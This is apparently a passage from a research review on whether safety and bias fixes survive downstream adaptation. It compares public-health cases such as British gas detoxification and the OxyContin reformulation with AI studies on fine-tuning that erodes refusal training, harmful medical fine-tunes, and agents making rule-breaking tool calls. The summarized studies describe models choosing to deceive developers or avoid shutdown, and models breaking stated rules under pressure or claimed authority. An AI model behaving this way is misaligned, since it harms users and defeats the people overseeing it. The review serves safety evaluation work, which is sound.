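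But only two of the 16 primary studies were upstream. One studied an Australian housing programme for Indigenous communities and found better infrastructure but no change in overcrowding or hygiene. The other used interviews to study agreements between US agencies that helped disabled people find work. Neither measured health. The reviewers rated eight of the 14 quantitative studies as weak, and none of the projects was strictly universal. So the review shows that some downstream programmes work, but it provides very little evidence on how they compare with upstream ones.

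The reviews also define "upstream" differently. McGill and colleagues classify a food tax as upstream. Ndumbe-Eyoh and Moffatt reserve the term for reforms that redistribute wealth, power and opportunity, and call measures that reduce people's exposure to hazards midstream. By their definition, reformulating food is midstream.

### Inequality and total harm in the same studies

All three reviews are mainly about who benefits rather than total harm. Under McGill and colleagues' method, a counselling programme that helped rich people most would count as widening inequality, even if it improved poor people's diets more than a tax did.

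Salt is one of the few subjects with figures for both the average change and the gap between social groups. In the early 2000s Britain began a programme that combined publicity with salt-reduction targets for food manufacturers. A study included in *Systematic Review on the Impact of Salt-Reduction Initiatives by Socioeconomic Position* (Contreras Navarro, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys from before and after. Average intake fell by about 0.9 grams a day, but the gap between social groups did not change. That result counts as a success if the goal is less heart disease, but not if it is a narrower gap. The study cannot separate the effect of the new recipes from that of the publicity.

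New York City's restrictions on trans fats in restaurant food had a similar result. Trans fat per purchase fell by the same amount whatever the neighbourhood's poverty rate, according to studies that Thomson and colleagues cite. In Finland, by contrast, alcohol-related deaths rose by 16% when alcohol prices fell by a third on average. Among people aged 30 to 59, mortality was highest for those with less education or lower incomes. The Finnish example at least shows that a nationwide price change can alter the number of deaths, an effect that most of the modelling studies only predict.

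Individual advice does not always favour the well-off. In a randomised trial in India described by Contreras Navarro and colleagues, families received nutrition messages by phone and online, along with a kitchen calendar and measuring spoons. Salt intake fell by 7.5% in the low-income group and by 1% in the high-income group. But cooking classes in New Mexico reduced sodium only among people with the highest incomes.

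### Household gas in Britain

Two product changes provide better evidence on total harm. Both were natural experiments, meaning they weren't made for research but researchers could still learn from them.

During the 1960s British gas suppliers removed most of the carbon monoxide from household gas. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that suicides involving gas fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. Suicides by other means generally rose, in some groups by enough to suggest that people had switched methods. But total suicides in England and Wales still fell by a third between 1962–63 and 1970–71, according to Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*. Kreitman thought a simple causal explanation likely, and argued that neither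 better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced this pattern.

Removing the poison from the gas supply worked because it took away a common and readily available danger, and many people did not replace it with another. It did not address the root of the problem, since the gas supply had not caused people's despair and removing the poison did not relieve it.

The effect on total suicides was much smaller elsewhere. In Scotland suicides fell by 10% between 1962 and 1975. In Northern Ireland they fell until 1973 and then rose well above their starting level, during a period of civil conflict. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, considered whether suicide was already rising in Scotland and the Netherlands for other reasons, which would have hidden part of the benefit. Changes in total suicides can overstate or understate the effect because they also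 reflect everything else that happened in those years.

Switching also differed between groups. Lester (1990) reported in *The effects of detoxification of domestic gas on suicide* that when the United States made the same change, men shifted to another method but women did not. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a December 2025 overview of reviews, gives results for 13 countries that detoxified household gas. Suicides by other means rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three.

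England and Wales may be an unusually good case. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (2025) summarises a review by Lim and colleagues of 62 evaluations of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. Suicides by the restricted means fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, but total suicides fell by a median of only 0.09. The middle half of the results for total suicides ranged from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65. Most of these restrictions covered methods that accounted for a smaller share of suicides than household gas had, and a small real benefit would be hard to detect when results vary this much.

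### OxyContin in the United States

Purdue Pharma introduced the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Many people misused it, and in August 2010 Purdue replaced the original tablets with a version that was harder to abuse but relieved pain just as well. Like a developer that retrains its model, Purdue changed the product once, for every customer in the United States.

A national change is difficult to study, because no part of the country escapes it and other policies change at the same time. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, got round this by comparing states. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new tablets had an effect, it should have been larger in places like Rhode Island. Their basic equation was

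Y(s,t) = a(s) + b(t) + d(t)M(s) + error,

where Y(s,t) is deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and M(s) is the state's rate of misuse before the change. The term a(s) allows for lasting differences between states, and b(t) for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. What remains is d(t), which measures how far high-misuse and low-misuse states had drifted apart by year t. If the new tablets mattered, d(t) should be flat until 2010 and move afterwards.

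Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse had almost no relation to its rate of heroin deaths. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in states where misuse had been higher. Each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013, or 3.6 after adjusting for painkiller misuse in general. A full percentage point is more than the difference between Rhode Island and Illinois. A more realistic difference of one standard deviation was associated with 0.5 more deaths per 100,000, compared with an average of about 1.06.

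Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014, as Purdue had intended when it redesigned the tablets. But some people who gave up OxyContin switched to heroin, which is more dangerous. In an earlier survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had turned to heroin. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation could explain up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no effect on total overdose deaths in those years, because changes in deaths from heroin and from other opioids roughly cancelled out.

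Some researchers have objected that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues reply that a slow earlier rise does not explain a sharp break that year. If wider opioid policies were responsible, misuse of painkillers in general should also have predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but they found that it did not. Evans, Lieber and Power reached similar conclusions using a different measure of exposure, the legal supply of oxycodone (the drug in OxyContin). In a brief for the Cato Institute, they also trace the timing of the shift to the reformulation.

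The longer-run results are worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extends the comparison to 2017. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illicit fentanyl, began to rise faster in the high-misuse states in 2013, and deaths from cocaine mixed or taken with these opioids later did too. By 2017, a state whose earlier misuse rate was one standard deviation higher had 4.7 more total overdose deaths per 100,000 people. Powell and Pacula think that the move to heroin enlarged the illegal market and that suppliers responded with fentanyl, which then reached people who may never have misused OxyContin.

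They also examined whether making the tablets harder to abuse might reduce deaths in the long run by leading fewer people to start misusing opioids. They used first-time admissions to drug treatment to check this, and found that these were rising faster in the more exposed states.

Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 nationally in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, when it more than doubled the rate they would otherwise have expected. These national figures deserve less confidence than the comparison between states. They rely on extrapolating to a country with no OxyContin misuse, and no state was close to that. They also imply that overdoses would have declined after 2010 without the reformulation, which Powell and Pacula concede may come from extrapolating too far. Over seven years, states also had more time to diverge for unrelated reasons. The link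 with heroin by 2013 is well established, and the net rise in deaths by 2017 is probable, but its size is uncertain.

The change to OxyContin looks like a success if we count only OxyContin misuse, neutral if we count total deaths up to 2013, and disastrous if we count total deaths up to 2017.

Extending the earlier accounting to include substitution shows how a fix can backfire. Suppose a fix would prevent H injuries if nobody switched to a substitute. If a share s of the people it affects do switch, and the substitute is k times as harmful as the original, the fix prevents a net H(1 − sk) injuries. When half of them switch, the fix does more harm than good if the substitute is more than twice as harmful. With British gas, sk was evidently well below 1. With OxyContin, it was probably close to 1 at first and rose above 1 as fentanyl made the substitute deadlier. The formula leaves out harm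 to people who never used the original product, such as the cocaine users.

### Four conditions for success at the source

In both cases a supplier changed one product for everyone, but one change saved lives and the other probably increased deaths, so acting at the source cannot by itself explain the difference. Such changes seem to work better when the source causes a large share of the harm, the change lasts without effort by users, there are few substitutes, and coverage is wide.

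The best supported of the four conditions is that the source must cause a large share of the harm. This is mostly arithmetic, because a fix cannot remove more harm than depends on the thing it fixes. The one-third fall in suicides in England and Wales was possible only because household gas had been involved in at least a third of them, unless something else was also lowering the total. Measuring that share before acting is difficult.

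The evidence moderately supports the second condition, that the change should last without effort by users. Taxes and recipe changes usually look fairer than advice, and one of the reviews in Thomson and colleagues found some evidence that compulsory food fortification is less likely to widen inequality than information campaigns. But most of this evidence is about who benefits, and much of it is modelled. In the OxyContin case, the new tablets stayed on the market and misuse of them stayed down, but this lasting change was not enough on its own. The condition may also be harder to meet for an AI model than for gas, because fine-tuning can undo part of a developer's fix, whereas a British household could not put the carbon monoxide back.

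The clearest contrast between the two cases supports the view that substitutes matter. State comparisons are strong evidence that the reformulation pushed people towards heroin, while the gas figures show that switching can be limited even when alternatives exist. The number of alternatives is therefore a poor guide to harm by itself. Harm also depends on how many people take up the alternatives and how dangerous those are, and both can differ between men and women or change over a few years. Two cases can't show how much of the difference came from substitutes, because the people, motives and markets also differed. People dependent on opioids and the dealers who supplied them both had strong reasons to turn to a replacement. Some users of AI models, such as fraudsters, may have a similar motive to switch to a less restricted model, but a pharmacy customer with a question about tablets probably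 does not.

Wide coverage has the least direct support, since none of these studies varied coverage while holding everything else constant. Rose's arithmetic implies that it matters, because a measure that reaches half the people at a given level of risk can prevent at most half of the cases at that level. New York's trans-fat ban applied to all licensed food establishments, and poor neighbourhoods benefited as much as rich ones, which is at least consistent with coverage mattering. Salt reduction leaves a gap in coverage, because manufacturers can put less salt in bread but can't control how much people add at the table. In Britain, people on low incomes were consistently more likely to add it. For a chatbot, the equivalent gap would include every application that still runs on the old version of the model.

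## Experiments on whether a fix survives fine-tuning and prompting

Carry-over, the t in the pharmacy accounting, is easier to measure than harm because researchers can measure it without any customers. They take a model with the fix and the same model without it, adapt both in the same way, and check how much of the difference remains. Few studies do all of this, and the results range from almost none of the difference remaining to nearly all of it, depending on the fix and on what the application developer did next.

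### Removing bias before fine-tuning

According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes in a pretrained model pass into the applications built on it. If this is right, one developer could reduce discrimination in thousands of products by removing the bias once. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), using RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that fills in missing words. Developers had to fine-tune RoBERTa for each task because it could not hold a conversation.

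One task was to identify people's occupations from their online biographies. The data covered more than 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations, and the researchers used a version without the pronouns. For each occupation they calculated

downstream bias = TPR(she/her) / TPR(he/him),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier identified correctly. A ratio of 1 means that it did equally well for both groups. The upstream measure came from the pretrained model. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon", after adjusting for how likely each pronoun was with the occupation left blank.

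The other task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here downstream bias was the false-alarm rate on harmless comments that mentioned a particular group, such as gay or Jewish people, relative to the overall rate. Upstream bias was how negatively the pretrained model completed sentences about each group, as scored by a second model.

Steed and colleagues then altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. For the occupation task, they used an algorithm that removes the gender-related part of the model's representation of each word. This reduced the upstream bias but had almost no effect on the fine-tuned classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons with he/him pronouns as those with she/her pronouns. Even at 50 times the algorithm's standard strength, the biases across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the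 untreated model.

The researchers also fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa with random starting weights, which had learned nothing from pretraining. Its occupational biases correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary version. The biographies were evidently enough to teach a classifier the stereotypes, even without pretraining. In the toxicity task, skipping pretraining or adding noise to the model lowered the typical bias a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

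They used a regression to separate the two influences:

log(downstream bias) = b0 + b1 × (upstream bias) + b2 × (bias in the fine-tuning data) + adjustments for the test sentence and the version of the model.

For occupations, bias in the fine-tuning data was measured as the share of biographies with she/her pronouns. A 10% increase in that share was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Cutting the upstream gap by 0.3, about as much as the algorithm achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Upstream bias mattered more for toxicity. An increase of one standard deviation in negative sentiment towards a group was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, while a 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions was associated with 6.3% more.

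Application developers may not be able to reduce bias much by fixing their fine-tuning data instead. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the biases hardly changed. Deleting every mention of the groups from the toxicity data seemed to help only if the model had not been pretrained. The pretrained version classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, perhaps because of how people use it on the web. So a factor can explain most of the variation in bias without being easy to fix, and pretraining mattered more than the debiasing results alone suggest.

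Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success with a fix applied before the final fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on one task with a penalty for relying on words that name particular groups, then fine-tuned it again on new data without the penalty. In their simplest test, both stages trained the model to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab. The figures below measure how far the false-alarm rate for sentences mentioning particular groups differs from the overall rate, so lower is better.

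| Training | Artificial test sentences | Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, no penalty | 21.5 | 35.6 |
| Two stages, no penalty | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| Two stages, penalty in the first | 10.0 | 34.3 |
| One stage, with penalty | 4.8 | 18.7 |

On the artificial sentences, the upstream fix achieved about 69% of the improvement from applying the penalty directly, but on the posts it achieved about 8%. The fix also looked weaker when the first stage used posts from a different website, Stormfront. The gap on the artificial sentences then fell from 20.0 to 12.2, but it fell to 14.0 even when the first stage had no penalty.

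The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The first uses an algorithm to edit the representations of words, while the second uses a penalty to train the whole model to make less biased decisions on a similar task, a more demanding intervention. Jin and colleagues also accept that fixing the final application directly usually works best. They defend the upstream fix because an application developer who inherits it does not have to collect data on people's ethnicity or dialect.

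### Bias under prompting

Many application developers never fine-tune a model and only write instructions for it, perhaps with a few worked examples. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that a model's bias does carry over when it is adapted this way. They tested four models, including two sizes of Llama 3, on 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. The grammar determines which one in half of the sentences and leaves it ambiguous in the rest.

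For each occupation, they measured the rate at which a model chose it when the sentence contained a male pronoun, minus the rate with a female pronoun. They calculated this first from the probabilities the model gave each occupation as a continuation of the text, and then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate question-answering test, correlations were at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

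The method of adaptation probably explains much of the contrast with RoBERTa. Fine-tuning changes the weights using new examples, whose own stereotypes can outweigh whatever was there before. A prompt changes only the input, so the weights were the same in the "before" and "after" tests. But the studies also used different types and sizes of model, and Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure throughout, while the RoBERTa study compared two.

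The correlation can be high even when the bias has shrunk. If three occupations have biases of 10, 20 and 30 before prompting and 5, 10 and 15 afterwards, the correlation is 1 although every bias has halved. Something similar happened with the larger Llama 3 model, whose average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% under a simple prompt.

A correlation also doesn't show that an upstream fix would work. The ordinary version of RoBERTa also had a positive correlation between upstream and downstream bias (0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity), yet reducing upstream bias had little effect on downstream bias. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes, although they suggest that correcting the underlying model may stop bias from spreading. Testing this would require reducing the bias in one copy of a model, giving the same prompts to that copy and an unaltered one, and comparing the answers.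 A fix seems more likely to survive prompting than fine-tuning, since prompting doesn't change the repaired weights, but this is a guess until someone runs the experiment. Deciding whom a pronoun refers to is also very different from screening job applicants in a realistic setting.

A prompt can also bring back behaviour that a fix appeared to have removed. Fine-tuning some models to write insecure code makes them behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to correct such models by further fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The bad behaviour declined in standard tests as the number of good examples grew, but under a system prompt about coding it persisted even with the largest number of examples. A developer who tested the corrected model only with ordinary questions would have overestimated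 how well the fix would work in a coding assistant.

### Refusal training after harmless fine-tuning

Whether a health chatbot gives its most dangerous answers depends more on its refusal training than on stereotypes. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken refusal training even when the new data contains nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes this research and reports that as few as 100 harmless examples can do serious damage. Application developers can screen their data for toxic or dangerous material, but they won't catch these examples because each one is harmless on its own.

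Recent models have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested two versions of Llama 3 with additional safety training. Before fine-tuning, neither gave a harmful answer to any of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, they gave harmful answers to 85.7% and 59.6% of them. Their ability to answer science questions and recall news articles declined much less, so an application developer who checked only that the model still performed its task would probably miss the loss of safety.

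How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends on the method. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only about 60 to 65% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions. With a method designed to preserve its internal representation of refusal, the model kept more of its safety but did slightly worse on the new task. Application developers therefore have some control over whether a fix survives fine-tuning, although a small company may not know that it has a choice.

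These experiments used fine-tuning that the researchers set up themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight variants of the small model Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official instruction-following version, though one of them scored 6.2 points higher. Four variants of another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no average loss of safety.

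The average for the Llama variants is hard to interpret, because one of the eight is the pretrained model, which never had refusal training. Leaving it out reduces the average loss to about 3.1 points. That is small compared with the laboratory results, but the test may not be very sensitive. A variant from which someone had deliberately removed the refusals scored only 1.9 points below the official version, so accidental damage could easily go unnoticed too.

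Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the variants without retraining them. They found a direction in the original model's internal activations that corresponds to safer behaviour, and turned it into a small update that can be added to any variant's weights. In the Llama family, this raised the safety score by an average of 8.5 points, more than the variants had lost. In the Qwen family, safety gains traded off more sharply against unnecessary refusals and general ability. Because the update is applied after adaptation, each application developer has to install it, which is less convenient than a single upstream fix.

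### Medical models

The closest evidence to the pharmacy's case comes from models fine-tuned on medical text. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical queries, called MedHarm, on subjects such as covert poisoning, lethal doses and harmful drug interactions. Many sound like questions from a clinician or a forensic scientist. A judging model scored every answer. The unsafe response rate is the share of queries whose answers contained any unsafe medical content, even if it was partial or hedged. The actionable harm rate counts only answers with concrete, step-by-step guidance that someone could use to cause harm.

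| Model | Unsafe response rate | Actionable harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 22.6% | 19.1% |

Each general-purpose model is in bold, followed by the medical models in its family. Among the Llama models, the unsafe response rate rose from 1.6% to 61.2% in one pair and only to 4.8% in another. So no single figure describes how much of Llama's refusal training carries over, even among medical products tested on the same questions.

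Suppose, for illustration, that the general Llama model would have given unsafe answers to 65% of the queries without safety training. The training would then have cut that rate by 63.4 percentage points. On that assumption, Medical-Finetuned kept about 95% of the improvement, Aloe about 65% and UltraMedical about 6%, even though a developer could truthfully report the same model-level improvement to all three companies.

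Comparisons between published models can't show which part of the medical training made the difference, because the training recipes differed in many ways at once. If a company started from the pretrained model rather than the version with refusal training, it had no refusals to preserve, so the comparison doesn't measure loss. The paper also identifies the judge inconsistently, as GPT-5 in the main text and GPT-5-mini in the appendix. The MedHarm scores are good evidence of how a model responds to dangerous requests, but few pharmacy customers ask how to poison someone without detection, so the scores are a poor estimate of the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

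Results from a Japanese test are consistent with the worse Llama results. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three-turn conversations that gradually lead towards a breach of medical ethics. Two other models scored each response from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The general model Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, and II-Medical-8B, a medical model fine-tuned from it, averaged 4.50. The larger versions, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), averaged 6.40 and 4.85. Because II-Medical's developer fine-tuned each medical model from its Qwen counterpart, these pairs are better evidence of an actual loss of safety, though they cover only one medical fine-tuning recipe.

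Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found no consistent difference in safety between medical models and their general-purpose counterparts. They gave models control of a simulated hospital robot and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They then measured the violation rate, the share of responses in which a judging model found at least one breach of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. Seven of the 14 medical models had a lower violation rate than their counterparts. The medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451).

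UltraMedical, which gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the MedHarm queries, was among the models that improved on the robot commands. Every model in the Llama family had a violation rate above 60% on that test, so medical fine-tuning had little safety to remove. Llama's refusal training apparently worked on written medical questions but did not extend to these commands. Safety training can thus carry over poorly even before anyone fine-tunes a model, because the application requires a different kind of output.

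### Whether earlier intervention lasts longer

These losses may occur because post-training changes a model only superficially. According to research cited in *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), it mainly affects the first few words of a response and leaves the model able to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. Safety learned during pretraining may go deeper. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mentions two earlier studies in which behaviour from pretraining was hard to remove later.

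Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One model's training text included millions of synthetic articles, stories and lectures about AI systems that resist temptation and behave well. These made up about 1% of the text. The researchers gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, while the model trained on the synthetic documents chose it 9% of the time.

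All the models went through identical post-training, with more than two million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, under a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the treated model. The relative reduction in bad choices fell only from 80% before post-training to about 74% after it. Adding documents in just the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a developer may be able to use the method without retraining a model from scratch.

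That is high carry-over, but the post-training was a weak test. Its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous content, so they did not work against what the model had learned about deception or power. The scenarios were short and offered only two options, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat the experiment with different random starting points. The treated models also scored up to 4 percentage points lower on general ability tests. After post-training, a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems behaved better than the ordinary model, which fits badly with the idea that the effects of early training simply last.

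In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, against harsher later training. They used midtraining to teach models, including one of about 110 billion parameters, the rules of a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time.

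The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the rules, and its answers favoured following them over making money about as often as before. Testing the model only with questions about its values would therefore have missed the change in its decisions.

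The ships and charters in the experiment are artificial, and Baines and colleagues note that leading companies may use better methods than the public ones the researchers copied. But the experiment suggests why its result differs from that of *Alignment Pretraining*. A small amount of later training that contradicts early training may undo it, even when a large amount of unrelated training does not. In the pharmacy's old customer-service chats, staff rarely told anyone to see a doctor, which would contradict a model's training to recommend medical help. A few hundred of those chats could weaken that training more than thousands of chats about opening hours.

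Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method in *Beyond Safe Data*, is meant to make a model check its own answers as it writes them and stop if one becomes unsafe. The researchers inserted a short label after each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text, marking the passage as safe or naming the kind of danger. They then post-trained the model in the same format. They compared their main model, which had 1.7 billion parameters, with one that learned to make these checks only in post-training.

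Both models still refused nearly all harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. They differed when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful examples, which quickly erased the safeguards in the model that had learned them late. Earlier intervention therefore helped mainly against deliberate removal of safeguards, which the pharmacy is not attempting.

The good result with mathematics depended on two measures taken by the company providing the model, which the tests assumed controlled the fine-tuning service. The company mixed a few dozen of its own post-training examples into the customer's data and added a marker to each conversation to trigger the safety check. Without these measures, the failure rate was 20.75% instead of 0% after harmless fine-tuning, and 79.5% instead of 7% after harmful fine-tuning. The fix could survive much better if a pharmacy fine-tunes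 through such a service than if it downloads the same model and trains it alone.

Li, Tang and colleagues also tested data filtering, in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that went from a harmful outcome to a drug that causes it, but kept statements that went from a drug to its side effects. A very small model trained on this text could still work backwards from a harm to a drug, and after harmless fine-tuning it answered 43.2% of requests for ways to cause harm. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought the figure close to zero but reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. A pharmacy could hardly use a chatbot that lacked information on side effects. With the self-checking method, the model answered 2.2% of the harmful requests and was 75% accurate on legitimate questions, though nobody knows whether this would hold for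 real drugs and a model of commercial size.

### What model cards tell application developers

An application developer choosing an underlying model would want to know what safety training it has had and how well that training survives adaptation. They would naturally look in the model card, a document that comes with a model and describes its abilities and limits. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Nearly all had a card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety.

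Many of those fields contain little a developer could use. Chae and colleagues found that the fields often include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but not the tests behind the warning, the failures testers saw or the conditions in which safety breaks down. The pharmacy could not repeat the tests after fine-tuning, because the card does not describe any.

Model cards also tend to omit where a model's safety behaviour came from. Developers often train one model on the answers or judgements of another, so a model may have learned how to refuse from a system not named on its card. Even stating whether the medical versions of Llama were fine-tuned from the pretrained model or the one with refusal training would help a buyer judge what safety behaviour fine-tuning could have removed.

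The number of downloads had almost no relation to how much a card covered. Coverage depended more on the company that wrote the card. These comparisons rest largely on counts of safety-related keywords, which are better for finding subjects a card omits than for judging how it treats the ones it includes. Chae and colleagues also argue for a safety card of their own design, which would record a model's ancestry, its safety training and the results of specified tests.

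Such a card would still describe the model before the pharmacy changed it. The MedHarm results show that products from the same model family can differ widely, and an upstream developer can't know what is in a customer's old chat logs. The pharmacy would need to test the model on the same dangerous and ordinary questions before and after fine-tuning, using the prompt it will deploy to customers.

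## Experiments that vary the model and the surrounding system

A fix that survives fine-tuning still operates within an application that has its own instructions, tools and filters. To separate the model's effect from the effects of the rest of the application, researchers could test every combination of several models and several systems. For the pharmacy, the models might be its current one, the same model with extra safety training, and a competitor's model. The systems might be a plain chatbot, a chatbot that can look up and cancel prescriptions, and that second chatbot with a filter added. The researchers would send the same requests to each combination and count the same harmful outcomes.

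Comparing cells within a column shows what changing the model does, and comparing them within a row shows what changing the system does. If y(i,j) is the rate of harm for model i in system j, then

y(i,j) = m + a(i) + b(j) + c(i,j),

where m is the overall average, a(i) is how far model i departs from it, b(j) is how far system j does, and c(i,j) is the interaction, or whatever the other terms leave unexplained. If c is close to zero everywhere, a better model lowers harm by the same number of percentage points in every application. If c is large, a model that is safer as a plain chatbot may be no safer once it can cancel prescriptions. Each cell also needs repeated tests, because otherwise c includes chance.

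The most useful experiment would compare two versions of one model that differ only in the alignment intervention. Outside researchers can rarely get both versions of a commercial model, so most published experiments compare different models, or keep the same model and change the system around it.

### Giving a chatbot tools

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to decline in words. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, can do harm without writing anything objectionable. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over to actions in five open models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: a chat question, a request to a model with suitable tools, and a request with the same tools plus the kind of pressure people use to talk models out of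 their safeguards.

Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe. Some rules caught requests for protected data, and others caught calls that left out a required approval. The main measure was the share of requests refused in chat for which the model then made an unsafe call. The researchers also used a neutral system prompt, one with safety reminders, and one that encouraged tool use.

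| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusal, all prompts | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

These figures are for ordinary requests. Under pressure, Qwen's rate rose to 66%, the highest in the study, but the other models' rates changed much less.

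By the formula above, the model accounts for about 70% of the variation among the 15 cells in the last three columns, the system prompt for 20%, and their interaction, together with chance, for 10%. These shares would change with different models or prompts. Even a modest interaction can affect which model to buy, though. Mistral did better than Llama under the neutral prompt but worse under the one with safety reminders.

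The experiment does not isolate the effect of the tools, because the wording of the prompts changed too. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the other prompts named specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this. Some refusals would probably also disappear if a user reworded the request in chat.

The results also don't show that the tools made these models more harmful overall. Gemma failed to refuse 37% of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 17% of them with tools. Mistral and Command R also had lower failure rates with tools. The two rates are not really comparable, because a model that calls no tool counts as safe. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The figures for Llama are also less certain than they appear in the table, since the paper reports its overall rate of unsafe calls as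 29% in the main results and 61% in a later experiment.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) report a larger change, from no violations without tools to as many as 85% with them. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger payments. Across 1,500 runs, some requests were plain, while others described the payment as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency. With tools, Llama broke the rules in 85% of the internal-adjustment scenarios and 63% of the plain ones. Mistral broke them in 76% of the internal-adjustment scenarios and none of the plain ones.

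The zero rate of forbidden transfers without tools is a poor baseline, because a model without tools cannot make one. Yu and colleagues also checked the written answers and found that Llama's never broke the rules, while Mistral's did in 18% of the arithmetic scenarios and 18% of the emergencies. The abstract nonetheless reports perfect compliance. Mistral's rate in the emergencies was also 18% with tools, so tools made no difference there. A fairer control would be to ask a model without tools to write out the transfer it would make, and score that by the same rules.

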